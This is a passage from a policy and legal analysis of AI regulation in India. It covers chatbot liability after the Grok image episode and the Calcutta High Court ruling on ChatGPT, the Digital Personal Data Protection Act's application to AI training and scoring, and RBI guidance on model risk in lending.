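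If the agency had instead downloaded the model and run it on its own computers, the developer would never have received, stored or transmitted the record. It would then be difficult to call the developer an intermediary or to say that it had published anything about the hotel.

### The government's action over Grok

Ministers were applying the intermediary rules to chatbots before this question had an answer. In early 2024, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then the junior IT minister, called an answer about the prime minister from Google's Gemini a direct violation of rule 3(1)(b), as Kashmir Reader reported. That rule requires intermediaries to try to stop their users from posting certain material. In March 2025, after Grok had produced profanity in Hindi, officials were considering whether the user, the model's creator or the host platform was liable, according to *Govt 'in touch with' X over Grok's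 responses* (Agrawal, 2025). They sent no formal notice at that time.

MeitY wrote to X Corp on 2 January 2026, after X users had prompted Grok to make sexualised images of women and children. According to LiveLaw's *Union Govt Writes To X Corp Over Alleged Misuse Of 'Grok' AI* (2026), the ministry told X to remove unlawful images, act against the accounts responsible, and review how Grok processes prompts, handles images and applies its safety guardrails. X had 72 hours to report back.

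The ministry called X a "significant social media intermediary" and relied on the IT Rules. It cited duties to have a chief compliance officer, keep unlawful material off the service, handle complaints, remove sexual content within 24 hours of a complaint (the limit at the time) and use technology to prevent the spread of obscene content. None of these duties for running a platform deals directly with how a model is designed.

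The ministry warned X that it could lose safe harbour and face prosecution if it did not comply. The possible charges included privacy and obscenity offences under the IT Act, as well as offences under the criminal code and the child protection act. The ministry also cited section 85 of the IT Act, under which the people in charge of a company's business are also guilty of its offence unless they prove that they did not know of it or took all due care to prevent it.

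*India Cautiously Locks Horns with X Over Grok 'Undressing' Controversy* (Sinha, 2026) reports that X obtained two more days and replied on 7 January. The reply was long, but the ministry found it inadequate because it lacked details of removals and of measures to prevent a repeat. ThePrint's *X 'accepts its mistake', assures it will comply with Indian laws* (2026) reported that unnamed government sources said on 11 January that about 3,500 items and more than 600 accounts had been removed, and that X had accepted its mistake.

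X conceded much less in its public statement. It wrote that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". That puts the responsibility on the user, which is also X's best legal argument.

Nobody tested the argument, and X kept its immunity. Supreme Court Observer's *Controversy over Grok's images* points out that the government kept its flexibility by dealing with X administratively, since a court ruling would have set a precedent for other generators. The government may not have wanted to go further. A government source quoted by Bhatia said it was "not keen on removing safe harbour provisions", though it was prepared to take a hard step. Sinha thinks the government was also wary of a fight with X's politically connected American owner. Malaysia and Indonesia, by contrast, blocked Grok.

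The ministry's threat to withdraw safe harbour made sense for users' posts, for which X is clearly an intermediary, but less sense for the images that Grok itself published. If those images were X's own content, X never had immunity for the ministry to withdraw. If they were users' content, X could keep its immunity by meeting the duties in the IT Rules, which gave the ministry little basis for ordering a review of the model.

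The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, objected that neither the act nor the rules give the ministry power to issue general compliance directions. It wanted legislation on the design of these systems, including compulsory adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model produce prohibited content before its release. It also wanted regulators to be able to order "algorithmic disgorgement", which generally means deleting a model, when a model is fundamentally unsafe and causes great harm. Tech Policy Press' *Analyzing Regulatory Gaps Revealed by India's Response to the Grok Debacle* criticises the government for relying on takedowns and avoiding binding obligations on AI systems. The criticism is fair, because removing 3,500 images does not stop a model from generating more.

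### The Calcutta High Court's view of ChatGPT

In May 2026, an Indian court considered how to classify a chatbot, although the case was about something ChatGPT had left out. IndiaMART, a large online marketplace for businesses, had sued OpenAI because ChatGPT did not show links to its site. OpenAI said it withheld the links because the United States Trade Representative had listed IndiaMART among markets associated with intellectual property violations. IndiaMART replied that ChatGPT still showed links to other marketplaces on that list.

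The Calcutta High Court refused to order OpenAI to include the links, as JSA's *ChatGPT is not an Intermediary says Calcutta High Court* (2026) explains. The judge compared a search engine to a directory that shows people where to find information, whereas a large language model uses what it has learned to generate a direct answer. On a preliminary view, the judge held that ChatGPT was "an active participant rather than a mere intermediary" and fell within the act's definition of an "originator". That term covers a person who sends, generates, stores or transmits an electronic message, or who causes someone else to receive one. The definition excludes intermediaries, so an originator has no safe harbour for the message.

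The ruling is weak authority. The judge left the final classification to a trial with technical evidence, and IndiaMART would have lost anyway because it had no legal right to appear in ChatGPT's answers. JSA, an Indian law firm, treats the order as an early signal of judicial thinking. IndiaMART appealed, but the parties settled out of court. On 17 November the appeal judges dismissed the case as not pressed, without reviewing the classification (Basak, 2026, *Indiamart Inter Mesh Limited vs Open Ai Inc. And Ors*).

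The accountant would have an easier case than IndiaMART in one respect, because the chatbot gave another person a false statement about her. The judge rejected IndiaMART's disparagement claim because OpenAI had not published anything damaging about the company.

Both sides can cite earlier decisions of the Delhi High Court. In *MySpace* (2016), the court let a site keep its immunity even though its software automatically reformatted users' uploads and inserted advertisements. The owner of an AI generator could argue that its process is also automatic, but MySpace's software did not create the songs that users uploaded. In *Christian Louboutin* (2018), a judge held that an online shop could lose immunity by taking an active part in sales. In *Amazon v. Amway* (2020), a larger bench of the same court rejected the distinction between active and passive intermediaries because it does not appear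 in section 79. The distinction behind the Calcutta judge's phrase "active participant" is therefore contested.

### Whether the user or the company is the author

The user can also fit the definition of an originator, which includes a person who causes a message to be generated. In *Generative AI*, Mohapatra sets out the argument that the model is a resource, the company provides it as an intermediary, and the user originates the output because the model produces nothing without a prompt. The company would then be like the maker of a word processor, who is not sued when a customer uses it to write a libellous letter.

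Holding the user responsible works well when the user decides what is unlawful about the output. If a man uses an AI tool to make a nude image from a colleague's photograph, he has chosen both the victim and the harm. This approach works badly when a user enters only an accountant's name and city, and the tool generates a false claim that the accountant was sentenced to prison.

One argument for treating the company as the author is that, as Supreme Court Observer notes, it controls the model's configuration, training data and filters, all of which shape the output. Section 11 of the IT Act also offers some support, because it attributes a record sent by an automated information system to the person who programmed the system or on whose behalf it was programmed. But Parliament wrote that section with electronic transactions in mind, and a court might not extend it to defamation or obscenity.

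The choice between user and company has practical consequences for both of them.

| | If the output is the user's content | If the output is the company's content |
|---|---|---|
| Safe harbour | The company has it while it meets the conditions of section 79 | The company has none for that output |
| Obscene image that the user requested | The user is the main defendant | Prosecutors can pursue the company for transmitting it and the user for causing that |
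| False accusation that the user did not request | There may be no defendant while the company keeps its immunity | The victim can sue the company for defamation |
| Duties under the IT Rules | They apply to the company as an intermediary | The company can argue that they do not apply to that output |

A company without immunity would be more exposed to prosecution for obscenity than for defamation. Section 67 of the IT Act punishes anyone who publishes or transmits obscene material, or causes its publication, and does not mention intent. In *Ranjit Udeshi* (1964), the Supreme Court upheld a bookseller's conviction under the old penal code without requiring proof that he knew the book was obscene. A prosecutor could argue that a company likewise need not know that a generated image is obscene. The image would still have to be obscene, and the Court held in *Aveek Sarkar* (2014) that nudity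 alone is not enough. Some humiliating images would therefore fall outside section 67.

Criminal defamation requires intent to harm a person's reputation, or knowledge or reason to believe that the statement will harm it. A company that has never seen its chatbot's answer probably doesn't meet this requirement. That defence weakens if the person complains and the chatbot keeps repeating the claim. A civil suit is the more realistic remedy because the person doesn't need to prove that the company meant to hurt them.

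When the user did not specify the content, the company is the more natural author under section 79. The accountant's conviction, for example, is hard to treat as "third party information" because it is unclear who the third party would be. But if companies were responsible for everything their models write, they might refuse to help a journalist summarise a corruption case or a novelist write a sex scene.

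A column in ThePrint argues that Grok fits neither the publisher nor the intermediary model, because users and the system both help create the information. The Calcutta judge reached a similar conclusion and asked for legislation that divides liability between developers and users "in proportion to their control and participation". This is close to the committee's graded liability, which Section 79 does not provide for because a company either has immunity for a given record or does not.

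### What the February 2026 rules assume

In its February 2026 amendment, MeitY assumed that a company offering a generator can be an intermediary. According to DSCI's *IT (Amendment) Rules, 2026* (2026), a summary from a data protection industry body, the labelling and removal duties fall on intermediaries that offer tools to create or disseminate synthetic content. In its July reply to Parliament, the government described a duty to prevent users from "creating, generating, modifying or disseminating" unlawful synthetic material. Under that description, the user is the creator, as X had argued in January.

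However, the ministry cannot widen the act's definition of an intermediary by making rules. If other courts follow the Calcutta judge, the owner of a standalone image generator could argue that it is not an intermediary for the images and so has no duty to label them. The labelling rules would then bind the platforms where synthetic images circulate, but perhaps not the services that make them. The usual penalty for breaking the rules is the loss of safe harbour, which such a company would not have anyway.

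The labelling duties would not help the accountant in any case, because they do not cover text. JSA (2026) notes a possible exception for text that amounts to a false document or false electronic record.

The government has since begun to argue for a narrower immunity. In August 2026 it told Meta that the company might not be an intermediary because its algorithms determine who receives content, according to sources cited in Open Magazine's *Meta Under Fire*. If a company can lose its protection for choosing who sees other people's posts, it should also lose it for composing the content. By November MeitY was discussing whether to reconsider section 79 itself, according to the digital rights group SFLC.in (2026), which cited the Indian Express. Business Standard reported that the changes under consideration would also let users seek faster removal of deepfakes and non-consensual images. Faster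 removal would help the man's colleague, whose image is on a public platform. It would help the accountant much less, because the chatbot can repeat the accusation to the next person who types her name.

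## Personal data used to train and run AI systems

The chatbot in the accountant's case invented a fact about her. Models also learn true facts about people, and companies use models to judge people. Suppose a nurse in Kochi lists her jobs on a public professional networking profile and writes there about night shifts and an old back injury. A developer copies her profile along with millions of others and trains a language model on them. She later moves to Bengaluru, where a letting agency uses the model to score prospective tenants. She gets a low score, and the agency lets the flat to somebody else.

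The drafting committee said that the DPDP Act governs the use of personal data to train models without consent. From May 2027 the Act will apply to some of the nurse's data, but it will probably never apply to the profile she published herself.

### Which parts of the act are in force

MeitY's *Commencement of provisions of the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (2025) brings the act into force in three stages. The notification is dated 13 November 2025, eight days after the release of the Guidelines.

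| Start date | Provisions |
|---|---|
| 13 November 2025 | Definitions; the Data Protection Board's legal existence; a bar on civil suits over matters within the Board's powers; a wider exemption for personal information in the Right to Information Act |
| 13 November 2026 | Registration of consent managers, companies through which people can give, review and withdraw consent |
| 13 May 2027 | Almost everything else, including consent, accuracy, erasure, individual rights, the exemptions, and the Board's inquiries and penalties |

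So in December 2026, no company has a duty under the act to ask for the nurse's consent, correct her data or erase it. The law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas puts the start of the main duties one day later, on 14 May 2027, because it counts from the notification's publication.

In January 2026 the ministry proposed bringing the date forward by cutting the preparation time from 18 months to 12, and gave companies until 4 February to comment, according to Storyboard18's *MeitY seeks industry views on fast-tracking DPDP Act rollout* (2026). The law firm IndiaLaw LLP reports that industry groups objected. The official statement in IANS's *Personal data protection* (2026), issued on 14 November, still gives the date as 13 May 2027.

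The Data Protection Board, which is supposed to enforce the act, still had no members on 14 November 2026, although MeitY had advertised for a chairperson and four members on 6 May (Hindustan Times, *Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members*, 2026). That day, the ministry announced that companies could apply to the Board to become consent managers. Verma (2026), in *DPDP Dilemma*, questions whether the Board is ready for them. Courts had been referring litigants to the Board since at least the summer (Chaudhary, *India's Data Protection Board*, 2026). Even with all its members appointed, the Board could not investigate the developer or the letting agency before May 2027.

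The Board's independence is also in doubt. The act requires it to function independently, but the central government appoints its members to two-year terms, may reappoint them, and must approve the hiring of staff. PRS Legislative Research's *The Digital Personal Data Protection Bill, 2023* warned that short, renewable terms could affect the Board's independence, and Siddiqui (2026) also questions it in *Is India's Data Protection Board Independent Enough To Protect You?* The concern is greatest when a complaint is about a government department, because the members would be ruling on the same government that decides whether to reappoint them.

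### What section 43A covers until then

Until the main duties start, the nurse has to rely on section 43A of the IT Act, which makes a company pay compensation if its negligence in securing sensitive personal data causes wrongful loss or gain to anyone. Rules from 2011 define sensitive data as passwords, financial details, health and medical information, sexual orientation and biometrics. *India's AI Governance Regime* (Krishnamurthy, 2026) gives leaks through insecure software connections and attacks on AI models as examples of what the section could cover.

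The section would help the nurse if the letting agency collected her bank statements and failed to protect them from a thief. It does little about AI training, because the developer has not leaked anything and the 2011 rules exclude information that is freely available in the public domain. The nurse's back injury is health information, but she wrote about it on a public page.

Krishnamurthy also suggests that sections 43 and 66 of the IT Act apply to stolen training data. Section 43 covers copying data from a computer without permission from the computer's owner or the person in charge of it. Here, only the networking site's permission matters, so the nurse would have no claim under this section if the site sold the developer access to its pages.

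### The profile that the nurse made public

From May 2027, a developer's first defence will be section 3(c)(ii) of the Ministry of Law and Justice's *The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (2023), which exempts personal data that a person has made public, or that someone else has made public because the law required it. The act's example is a blogger who puts her own personal data on social media. The exemption was new in the 2023 bill, according to DeepStrat's *India's Privacy Bill (DPDP, 2023)*.

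This exemption removes much more than the need for consent. The developer has no duty under the act to keep its copy of the nurse's public profile secure or accurate, or to erase it when she objects. The special protections for children don't apply to exempt data either, so on the act's plain wording, a developer can train on a 15-year-old's public posts as freely as on an adult's.

The exemption depends on who published the data, which a scraper often cannot tell.

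| What the developer copied | Who published it | Is it exempt? |
|---|---|---|
| The nurse's profile | The nurse | Yes |
| Her entry in an official register of nurses | The body that keeps the register | Yes, if a law obliges that body to publish it |
| A colleague's post that names her | The colleague | No, unless she caused the colleague to publish it |
| Her own post about her mother's diabetes | The nurse | Not as far as it concerns her mother |
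| Her salary, from a leaked staff file | Whoever leaked it | No |

A developer can scrape all five items in a single afternoon, and would have to sort them one by one to comply. The wording also leaves open what happens if she deletes her profile after the developer has copied it. The developer can argue that she did make the data public, but she can reply that because it is no longer available, each new use needs a legal basis.

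The act also has geographic limits. It covers processing abroad only in connection with offering goods or services to people in India. A foreign developer that sells its chatbot to Indians would probably be covered, but one that trains abroad on Indian profiles and sells only to other countries probably would not be. An Indian firm that labels foreigners' photographs under a contract with a foreign developer is exempt from most of the act's duties but must still keep the photographs secure.

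### Training on the rest of her data

For data outside the exemption, the developer needs either consent or one of the "certain legitimate uses" in section 7.

Consent must be free, specific, informed, unconditional and unambiguous, and the person must give it by a clear action. The company must first give her a notice that identifies the data and the purpose, and if a dispute arises, it must prove that it did so. Consent covers only data necessary for the stated purpose. In the act's example, a patient agrees to let a telemedicine app access her phone contacts, but her consent doesn't cover the contacts because the app doesn't need them.

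If the nurse asks a health chatbot about her back, the company can use her question to answer her. It can do that without training its next model on the question, so her agreement to a single bundle of terms would probably not cover training. The company could ask for separate consent to training. It is uncertain how precisely it must describe that purpose, but "improving our services" looks too vague, because consent must be specific.

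None of the legitimate uses explicitly covers training. The closest covers data that a person volunteers for a stated purpose without objecting to its use, but the health chatbot could again use that data only to answer her. Another covers "the purposes of employment", so a hospital might try to use it to justify training a staffing model on its nurses' shift records. European law is more flexible because it also lets companies use personal data if they show that their legitimate interests outweigh the person's. The Indian act has no equivalent, so it is stricter than European law on the colleague's post, though it is far more lenient on the nurse's own profile.

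A developer might also rely on the research exemption. Section 17(2)(b) exempts research, archiving and statistical work from the act if the processing is necessary for that work and meets government standards, and the personal data is not used to make a decision specific to the person it describes. The standards are set out in Rule 16, according to DPDP Wiki, an online guide to the act. They include limits on how much data a researcher uses and how long she keeps it.

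Parliament did not define research or confine it to universities. A company could argue that developing a model is research and that it used the nurse's data to learn language patterns without deciding anything about her. This argument is stronger for an experimental model than for a commercial product. It would not protect the letting agency, because a tenant score is a decision specific to a person.

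A developer that finishes training before 13 May 2027 does not breach the consent requirement, which takes effect on that date. Storage counts as processing, so the developer would need a legal basis to keep the non-exempt part of its dataset after that. But it could delete the dataset, keep the model, and argue that the model contains no personal data. If people consented before the start date, a company may keep processing their data for the purpose they agreed to until they withdraw consent, as long as it sends them a notice as soon as reasonably practicable.

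The committee's statement about training is therefore accurate for leaked files, private messages, and posts in which one person writes about another. But the act does not apply to much of what people post about themselves on the open web, so it does not prohibit training on that data without consent.

### Why erasure and purpose limits are hard to apply to a model

If the nurse had consented to training on her chats, she could withdraw her consent at any time. The company would then have to stop processing her data within a reasonable time and erase it, unless another law required the company to keep it. In a database, this means finding and deleting the rows about her.

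A trained model consists of parameters, which can number in the billions, rather than such rows. During training, a program runs text through the model, measures the error in its prediction of each next word, and slightly adjusts the parameters to reduce that error. The nurse's messages change many parameters by tiny amounts, as does everyone else's text. Deleting her messages from the dataset afterwards does not change the parameters.

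An AI model may be able to reproduce personal data from its training text. In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues prompted GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and got it to repeat real people's names, phone numbers and email addresses from that text.

The developer can be certain of removing her influence if it retrains the model without her messages, but retraining a large model is extremely expensive. Adjusting the finished model so that it no longer produces the information costs less, but it is then hard to prove that the information is gone. The cheapest option is a filter that blocks answers about her. A filter hides the data without erasing it, and anyone who obtains the model without the filter can try to extract the data.

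The act requires any of these steps only if the parameters count as her personal data. It defines personal data broadly, as information about a person who could be identified from it or in connection with it. She has a good argument that the model contains her personal data if somebody can extract her phone number from it, but almost none if her messages only improved the model's grammar.

The developer can also argue that the training was lawful and is already complete, because withdrawing consent does not affect the legality of earlier processing. It can also refuse to erase data that it needs for the specified purpose, which it may have described as "developing and operating" the model. If a court accepted that refusal, the right to erasure would have very little effect on AI companies, because each could write its own exception into the notice.

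Limits on the purposes for which data can be used are also hard to apply to training. The nurse may have agreed to training so that a health chatbot would give better answers, but the developer then rents the same model to a letting agency. The agency doesn't receive her messages, but it uses a model that learned from them. The requirement that data be necessary is equally hard to apply, because a model trained on millions of people would work about as well without any one of them. Taken literally, the test could exclude each person's data in turn until none was left.

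People have the weakest rights against developers that use their personal data without asking. Under the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, the rights of access and erasure in sections 11 and 12 apply only where a person previously gave consent or volunteered the data. A developer that trained a model on someone's leaked salary without asking would breach the act, but that person would have no right to make the developer disclose it. She could complain to the Data Protection Board if she found out some other way.

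Consent managers can show a person the consents she has given through them and help her withdraw those consents, but they would not show a scraper's copy of her data.

### The tenant score

A letting agency is a data fiduciary because it decides why and how to use a nurse's rental application. If it sends her details to a developer's AI model for scoring, it remains responsible for them regardless of the contract between the two companies. If the developer also keeps her details to train future models, it becomes a data fiduciary too, because it is using them for its own purpose.

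The agency may not need formal consent. One of the act's examples of a legitimate use is an estate agent using a woman's data to find her a rented home after she messages the agent for help. The agency can argue that checking whether she would be a reliable tenant is part of that service, but she can argue that she wanted a list of flats and that assessing her character is a different purpose.

Section 8(3) requires the agency to ensure that her data is complete, accurate and consistent if it is likely to use the data for a decision that affects her. If the model confused her with another nurse whom a landlord had evicted, the agency would be in breach. The case is harder if every fact is correct but the model has learned to treat night-shift workers as bad tenants, because the section governs the quality of data and there may be no false data to correct.

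She could try to argue that the score itself is inaccurate data. The act defines data to include opinions, so a score attached to her name is personal data, and she never made it public. But a score is usually a prediction, and without the flat she cannot show that she would have paid the rent on time.

The act has no separate regime for automated decisions, as Krishnamurthy notes. It gives the nurse no right to an explanation of the score or to human review. European law, by contrast, restricts significant decisions that companies make solely by automated means. If she has the right of access, she can get a summary of her data and of what the agency did with it. She might learn from it that a score exists, but not why hers was low.

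Section 17(3) lets the government exempt chosen data fiduciaries, including startups, from the duties on notice, accuracy and erasure and from the right of access. Those are most of the provisions that would help the nurse against a scoring company.

The government can designate companies as "significant data fiduciaries" based on the volume and sensitivity of their data and the risks they create. These companies must appoint a data protection officer based in India and an independent auditor, and periodically assess the risks to people's rights. Storyboard18 expected large technology companies to be among them once designations began. The government has since issued an order clarifying the audit duty, according to India Briefing's *DPDP Order 2026 Clarifies Consent and Data Audit Requirements in India* (2026).

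Rule 13 is the closest the data protection rules come to an AI provision. A significant data fiduciary must check that its technical measures, including "algorithmic software", are unlikely to put people's rights at risk. The rule lists software for hosting, displaying, modifying, storing and sharing personal data, among other things. It does not mention training or scoring, although a regulator could perhaps count scoring as "modification".

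### Penalties without compensation

The Board will be able to fine a company only if it finds a significant breach. The maximum fine depends on which duty the company broke.

| Breach | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|
| Failing to take reasonable security safeguards | ₹2.5 billion (₹250 crore) |
| Failing to report a data breach to the Board or the people affected | ₹2 billion |
| Breaking the rules on children's data | ₹2 billion |
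| Breaking the extra duties of significant data fiduciaries | ₹1.5 billion |
| Breaking any other provision, including those on consent, accuracy and erasure | ₹500 million |

Training on the nurse's data without a legal basis falls under the last row, not the first figure, which newspapers tend to quote. The caps are fixed sums, so they are a much smaller burden for a global AI company than for the letting agency. The government may raise them to as much as double the original amounts without going back to Parliament.

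The Board's power to give directions could matter more to a developer than a fine. Section 27(2) lets the Board, after hearing the company, issue any directions it considers necessary. This is broad enough to support an order to retrain or delete a model, the remedy that the Internet Freedom Foundation wanted after the Grok affair. A developer would no doubt appeal, and the tribunal might well find deletion disproportionate if a filter would protect the complainant.

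Before complaining to the Board, the nurse must use the company's own complaints channel. If the Board considers her complaint false or frivolous, it can order her to pay costs. If it fines the company, the whole sum goes to the government, because the act does not provide for compensating her.

The government is to repeal section 43A of the Information Technology Act on the day the main duties under the Digital Personal Data Protection Act begin, the law firm Fox Mandal notes. A person whose bank details leak in April 2027 can seek compensation under that section. If the same leak happens in June, the company faces a much larger possible penalty, but the victim has to find another basis for a claim.

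Section 39 may make that harder, because it bars civil courts from hearing "any matter for which the Board is empowered". A company could argue that this covers every claim arising from misuse of data. The better reading may be that it does not cover compensation claims, since the Board cannot award compensation. Section 38 also helps the victim, because it keeps other laws in force alongside the act unless they conflict with it.

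### The argument over exemptions for developers

Developers have a reasonable case for a wider exemption. They cannot contact everyone mentioned on a web page, or reliably tell whether a photograph was posted by its subject or by her friend. Companies that strictly obeyed the consent rule might discard a lot of text in Indian languages, which is already scarcer online than English text. Developers can also argue that the nurse suffered her loss when the agency scored her, and that the act would still apply to the agency.

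Section 17(5) of the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023 allows the government, during the five years after the act commences, to exempt any class of data fiduciary from any provision for as long as it specifies. The government could therefore exempt every AI developer from the consent requirement with one notification, without needing Parliament's approval.

The objection to an exemption for AI training is that training can expose people, because models sometimes repeat the personal data they have learned. Someone who posts her work history for recruiters has not agreed to let a chatbot repeat it to strangers, and someone whose photograph was posted by a friend did not choose to share it. An exemption also removes developers' reason to filter out phone numbers and medical details before training, which is far easier than removing them afterwards.

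Developers have a much better case for an exemption from consent than for one from the whole act. It may be impossible to ask millions of strangers for permission, but a developer can still secure its dataset, remove obvious identifiers and honour objections before the next training run. The present exemption for public data requires none of this. The committee wanted any copyright reform that enabled large-scale training to include adequate protection for the people whose data developers use.

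### Exemptions for the state

The state has broader exemptions than any developer. It can process data without consent to perform any function under Indian law, or to provide benefits and licences under prescribed conditions. It has no duty to erase data once the purpose for processing it ends. The central government can also exempt a public body from the entire act under section 17(2)(a), on grounds such as security and public order.

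If a police force trained a facial recognition system on driving licence photographs, including the nurse's, it would be free of most duties even if the government had not exempted it by name. Section 17(1)(c) lifts those duties for data processed "in the interest of" preventing or investigating offences. The force would still have to keep the photographs secure, but the nurse could not make it erase hers. If the system wrongly matched her to a suspect, the force could argue that its duty to ensure accuracy did not apply.

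Parliament required that processing by companies enforcing a legal claim be "necessary", but required only that processing by the police serve the interest of preventing or investigating crime. The government has a fair argument for some exemption, since the police cannot ask a suspect's permission to investigate him, but that argument does not explain why the requirement for the police is weaker.

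PRS Legislative Research warned that the security exemptions could lead the state to violate the right to privacy by collecting and keeping more data than it needs. The Supreme Court recognised that right in *Puttaswamy* (2017) and held that any intrusion by the state must be lawful, pursue a legitimate aim and be proportionate. *The Structural Hole In India's Data Protection Law* (Chakravarty, 2026) cites the judgment in criticising the act's treatment of the state. A court could still apply the test to the police database where the act does not, but the nurse would have to bring a constitutional case.

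The state has also benefited from the timetable. In January 2026 MeitY proposed bringing the section 17(2) exemptions into force immediately, according to the Takshashila Institution (2026), a policy research centre. The change to the Right to Information Act had already taken immediate effect in November 2025. Previously, officials could withhold personal information if it was unrelated to public activity or interest, or if disclosure would unjustifiably invade someone's privacy. They can now withhold any personal information, although a separate clause still allows disclosure when the public interest outweighs the harm. Officials may therefore use the data protection law to refuse a journalist who asks which of them approved the police system, even though that law does not yet protect the nurse.

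## AI in lending and securities trading

Finance is the strongest case for the Guidelines' reliance on sectoral regulators. The RBI licenses the banks that score borrowers, inspects their files, and can order them to stop a line of business. SEBI has similar powers over stockbrokers, exchanges and fund managers. By contrast, no regulator licenses the letting agency that scored the nurse or inspects its software.

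These powers do not depend on a law about AI. In April 2024 the RBI barred Kotak Mahindra Bank, a large private bank, from signing up customers online and issuing new credit cards because of weaknesses in its computer systems. The RBI lifted the ban ten months later. It could issue a similar order against a bank whose lending model had gone wrong.

### A bank refuses a loan

Suppose a tailor in Surat uses a bank's app to apply for a ₹400,000 loan to buy an embroidery machine. The bank buys credit scores from a start-up, whose model uses the tailor's bank statements, electricity bills and past repayments. His score is low, and the bank turns him down within a minute.

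The RBI had binding rules on much of this transaction before it wrote any for AI. Its digital lending directions of May 2025, which the RBI later moved into separate rulebooks for each type of lender, allow the app to collect only the data it needs, and only with the tailor's consent. The app may not read his contacts or call logs. The lender must record basic facts such as his occupation and income before it lends, and it is responsible for the conduct of companies that help it assess borrowers.

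Under the RBI's 2023 directions on outsourcing IT services, a bank remains responsible for work it hands to a supplier, and its contract must let both the bank and the RBI audit that supplier. Separate directions cover cybersecurity, and the RBI added to these in November 2026 with consolidated security rules for non-bank payment companies (Kawale, 2026, *RBI tightens cyber oversight of non-bank payment firms amid AI vulnerabilities*).

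None of these rules sets a standard for the score itself. The bank could obtain consent, store the data securely and audit the start-up's servers, and still refuse the tailor because the model associated his postal district with late repayment. The RBI's fair practices code forbids banks to discriminate by sex, caste or religion in lending, but it does not mention districts, even though in many Indian cities a person's district is a reasonable indicator of their religion or caste.

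### What the FREE-AI committee found

The RBI addressed AI models directly in December 2024 by setting up a committee on a "Framework for Responsible and Ethical Enablement of Artificial Intelligence", or FREE-AI. Pushpak Bhattacharyya, a professor at IIT Bombay, chaired it, according to the law firm Lakshmikumaran & Sridharan. MeitY's drafters later adapted the committee's seven principles.

The FREE-AI Committee's report of August 2025 contains only non-binding recommendations, although the headline of Khaitan & Co's *FREE-AI Committee Report* (2025) refers to "RBI Directions".

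The committee had data that MeitY's drafters lacked. Its report, published by RBI (2025), draws on a survey of 612 banks, finance companies and other supervised firms, which together held nearly 90% of the assets in the groups surveyed. Only 127 of them, or 20.8%, were using or developing AI. Most of these relied on simple rule-based systems or moderately complex machine learning. Customer support and credit underwriting were among the most common uses, and the smallest cooperative banks hardly used AI.

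Controls were limited even among the firms that had adopted AI. Only 15% used tools to interpret their models' results, and 18% kept audit logs. About 35% checked for bias and fairness, but mostly during development rather than after deployment. A bank with neither logs nor interpretation tools would struggle to explain a loan applicant's score to an RBI inspector, let alone to the applicant. Adoption has probably risen above 20.8% since the survey was done in 2025, but it is harder to guess whether controls have kept up.

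The committee made 26 recommendations. Several would help firms build AI by providing shared data infrastructure for the financial sector, a sandbox for experiments, and models developed in India for financial work. The committee also wanted each firm to have controls: a board-approved AI policy, an inventory of its AI systems, audits in proportion to risk, adversarial testing, and a way to report AI incidents to the regulator. Firms would also tell customers when they are dealing with AI.

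### Tolerance for a first mistake

The committee's most debatable proposal is that supervisors should be lenient about a firm's first or one-off AI error if the firm has taken proper precautions, such as audits and incident reporting. It reasoned that AI systems are probabilistic, so even a careful firm will sometimes get a wrong result. A firm would lose this leniency if it repeated the breach, was grossly negligent or failed to fix a known problem.

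The leniency would apply only to how the supervisor treats the firm. The committee wanted firms to remain liable for their customers' losses, so the proposal would not reduce any claim the tailor has against the bank.

A sensible argument for leniency is that the RBI depends on firms to report what goes wrong, and a bank that expects a penalty for every reported error has a reason not to look for errors. Aviation regulators have long offered pilots and airlines similar leniency in exchange for reporting.

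But a "one-off" error by a model can affect many people. A loan officer who misreads a bank statement harms one applicant, while a model that misreads every statement that shows cash income may reject thousands of tailors and shopkeepers before anybody notices. The bank could still describe this as its first mistake, so a supervisor would need to consider how many people the error affected and how long the bank took to find it, as well as how many errors there had been.

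### What RBI did with the advice

In August 2024, before it appointed the committee, the RBI published a draft circular on lenders' credit models, *Regulatory Principles for Management of Model Risks in Credit*, with principles that lenders "shall" adopt. It cited its powers under the Banking Regulation Act and two other statutes and planned to give lenders six months to validate their existing models.

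In June 2026 the RBI presented a new draft, *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* (RBI, 2026), as the successor to both that circular and the committee's report. It covers far more than the 2024 draft. It applies to models of every kind, even a spreadsheet that sets loan rates, and to credit bureaus as well as lenders. However, it is guidance "intended to assist" firms, almost all its instructions use "should", and the RBI's directions prevail over it where they conflict.

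The RBI issued the final version on 3 December 2026. According to EconoTimes' *RBI Issues Model-Risk Guidance Covering AI and Third-Party Systems* (2026), it keeps the main features of the draft. Firms are accountable for the outcomes of every model they use, including those they buy. They should independently validate a supplier's model even if the supplier has certified it, and their board's risk committee should approve any high-risk model. People should be able to override a model or switch it off.

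The table compares the FREE-AI committee's proposals with the June draft.

| Committee's proposal | RBI's June 2026 draft |
|---|---|
| AI policy approved by the board | A board-approved framework for all models, including AI |
| Inventory of AI systems | An inventory of all models; a firm should use no model that is missing from it |
| Adversarial testing | Testing of this kind, particularly for models that deal with customers or generate content |
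| Telling customers about AI | A warning to anybody using an AI system, with a human on request |
| Reporting AI incidents to the regulator | Only periodic internal review of incidents and near misses |
| Leniency for a first error | Not mentioned |

If the tailor's bank had followed the draft, it would have tested the start-up's model before using it, checked whether it treated some groups of customers unfairly, and looked for spurious correlations. A model that decides loans would probably fall in a high risk tier, because the bank should weigh the consequences for consumers when it assigns the tier. DSCI's *Brief on RBI’s Draft Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management* (2026) adds that for AI the tier also depends on how much autonomy the model has. A model that refuses people within a minute, with no officer involved, has a good deal of autonomy.

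The guidance makes none of the committee's proposals binding. The binding duties are still the older ones on digital lending, outsourcing and security. The RBI has said that further requirements for AI may follow, but has given no date. In July 2026 it also proposed data governance rules that would cover the quality of lenders' data and how they share it with third parties, with comments due by 17 August, according to ANI's report, *RBI's New Data Governance Rules for Banks, NBFCs* (2026).

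A bank has more reason, however, to follow guidance from its own supervisor than from a ministry. The RBI inspects the bank, can ask why it departed from the guidance, and has formal powers to use if it dislikes the answer. A large bank will probably treat most of the "shoulds" as instructions. In a dispute, though, the RBI would have to show that the bank had broken a direction or a statute, and the tailor could not claim rights under the guidance.

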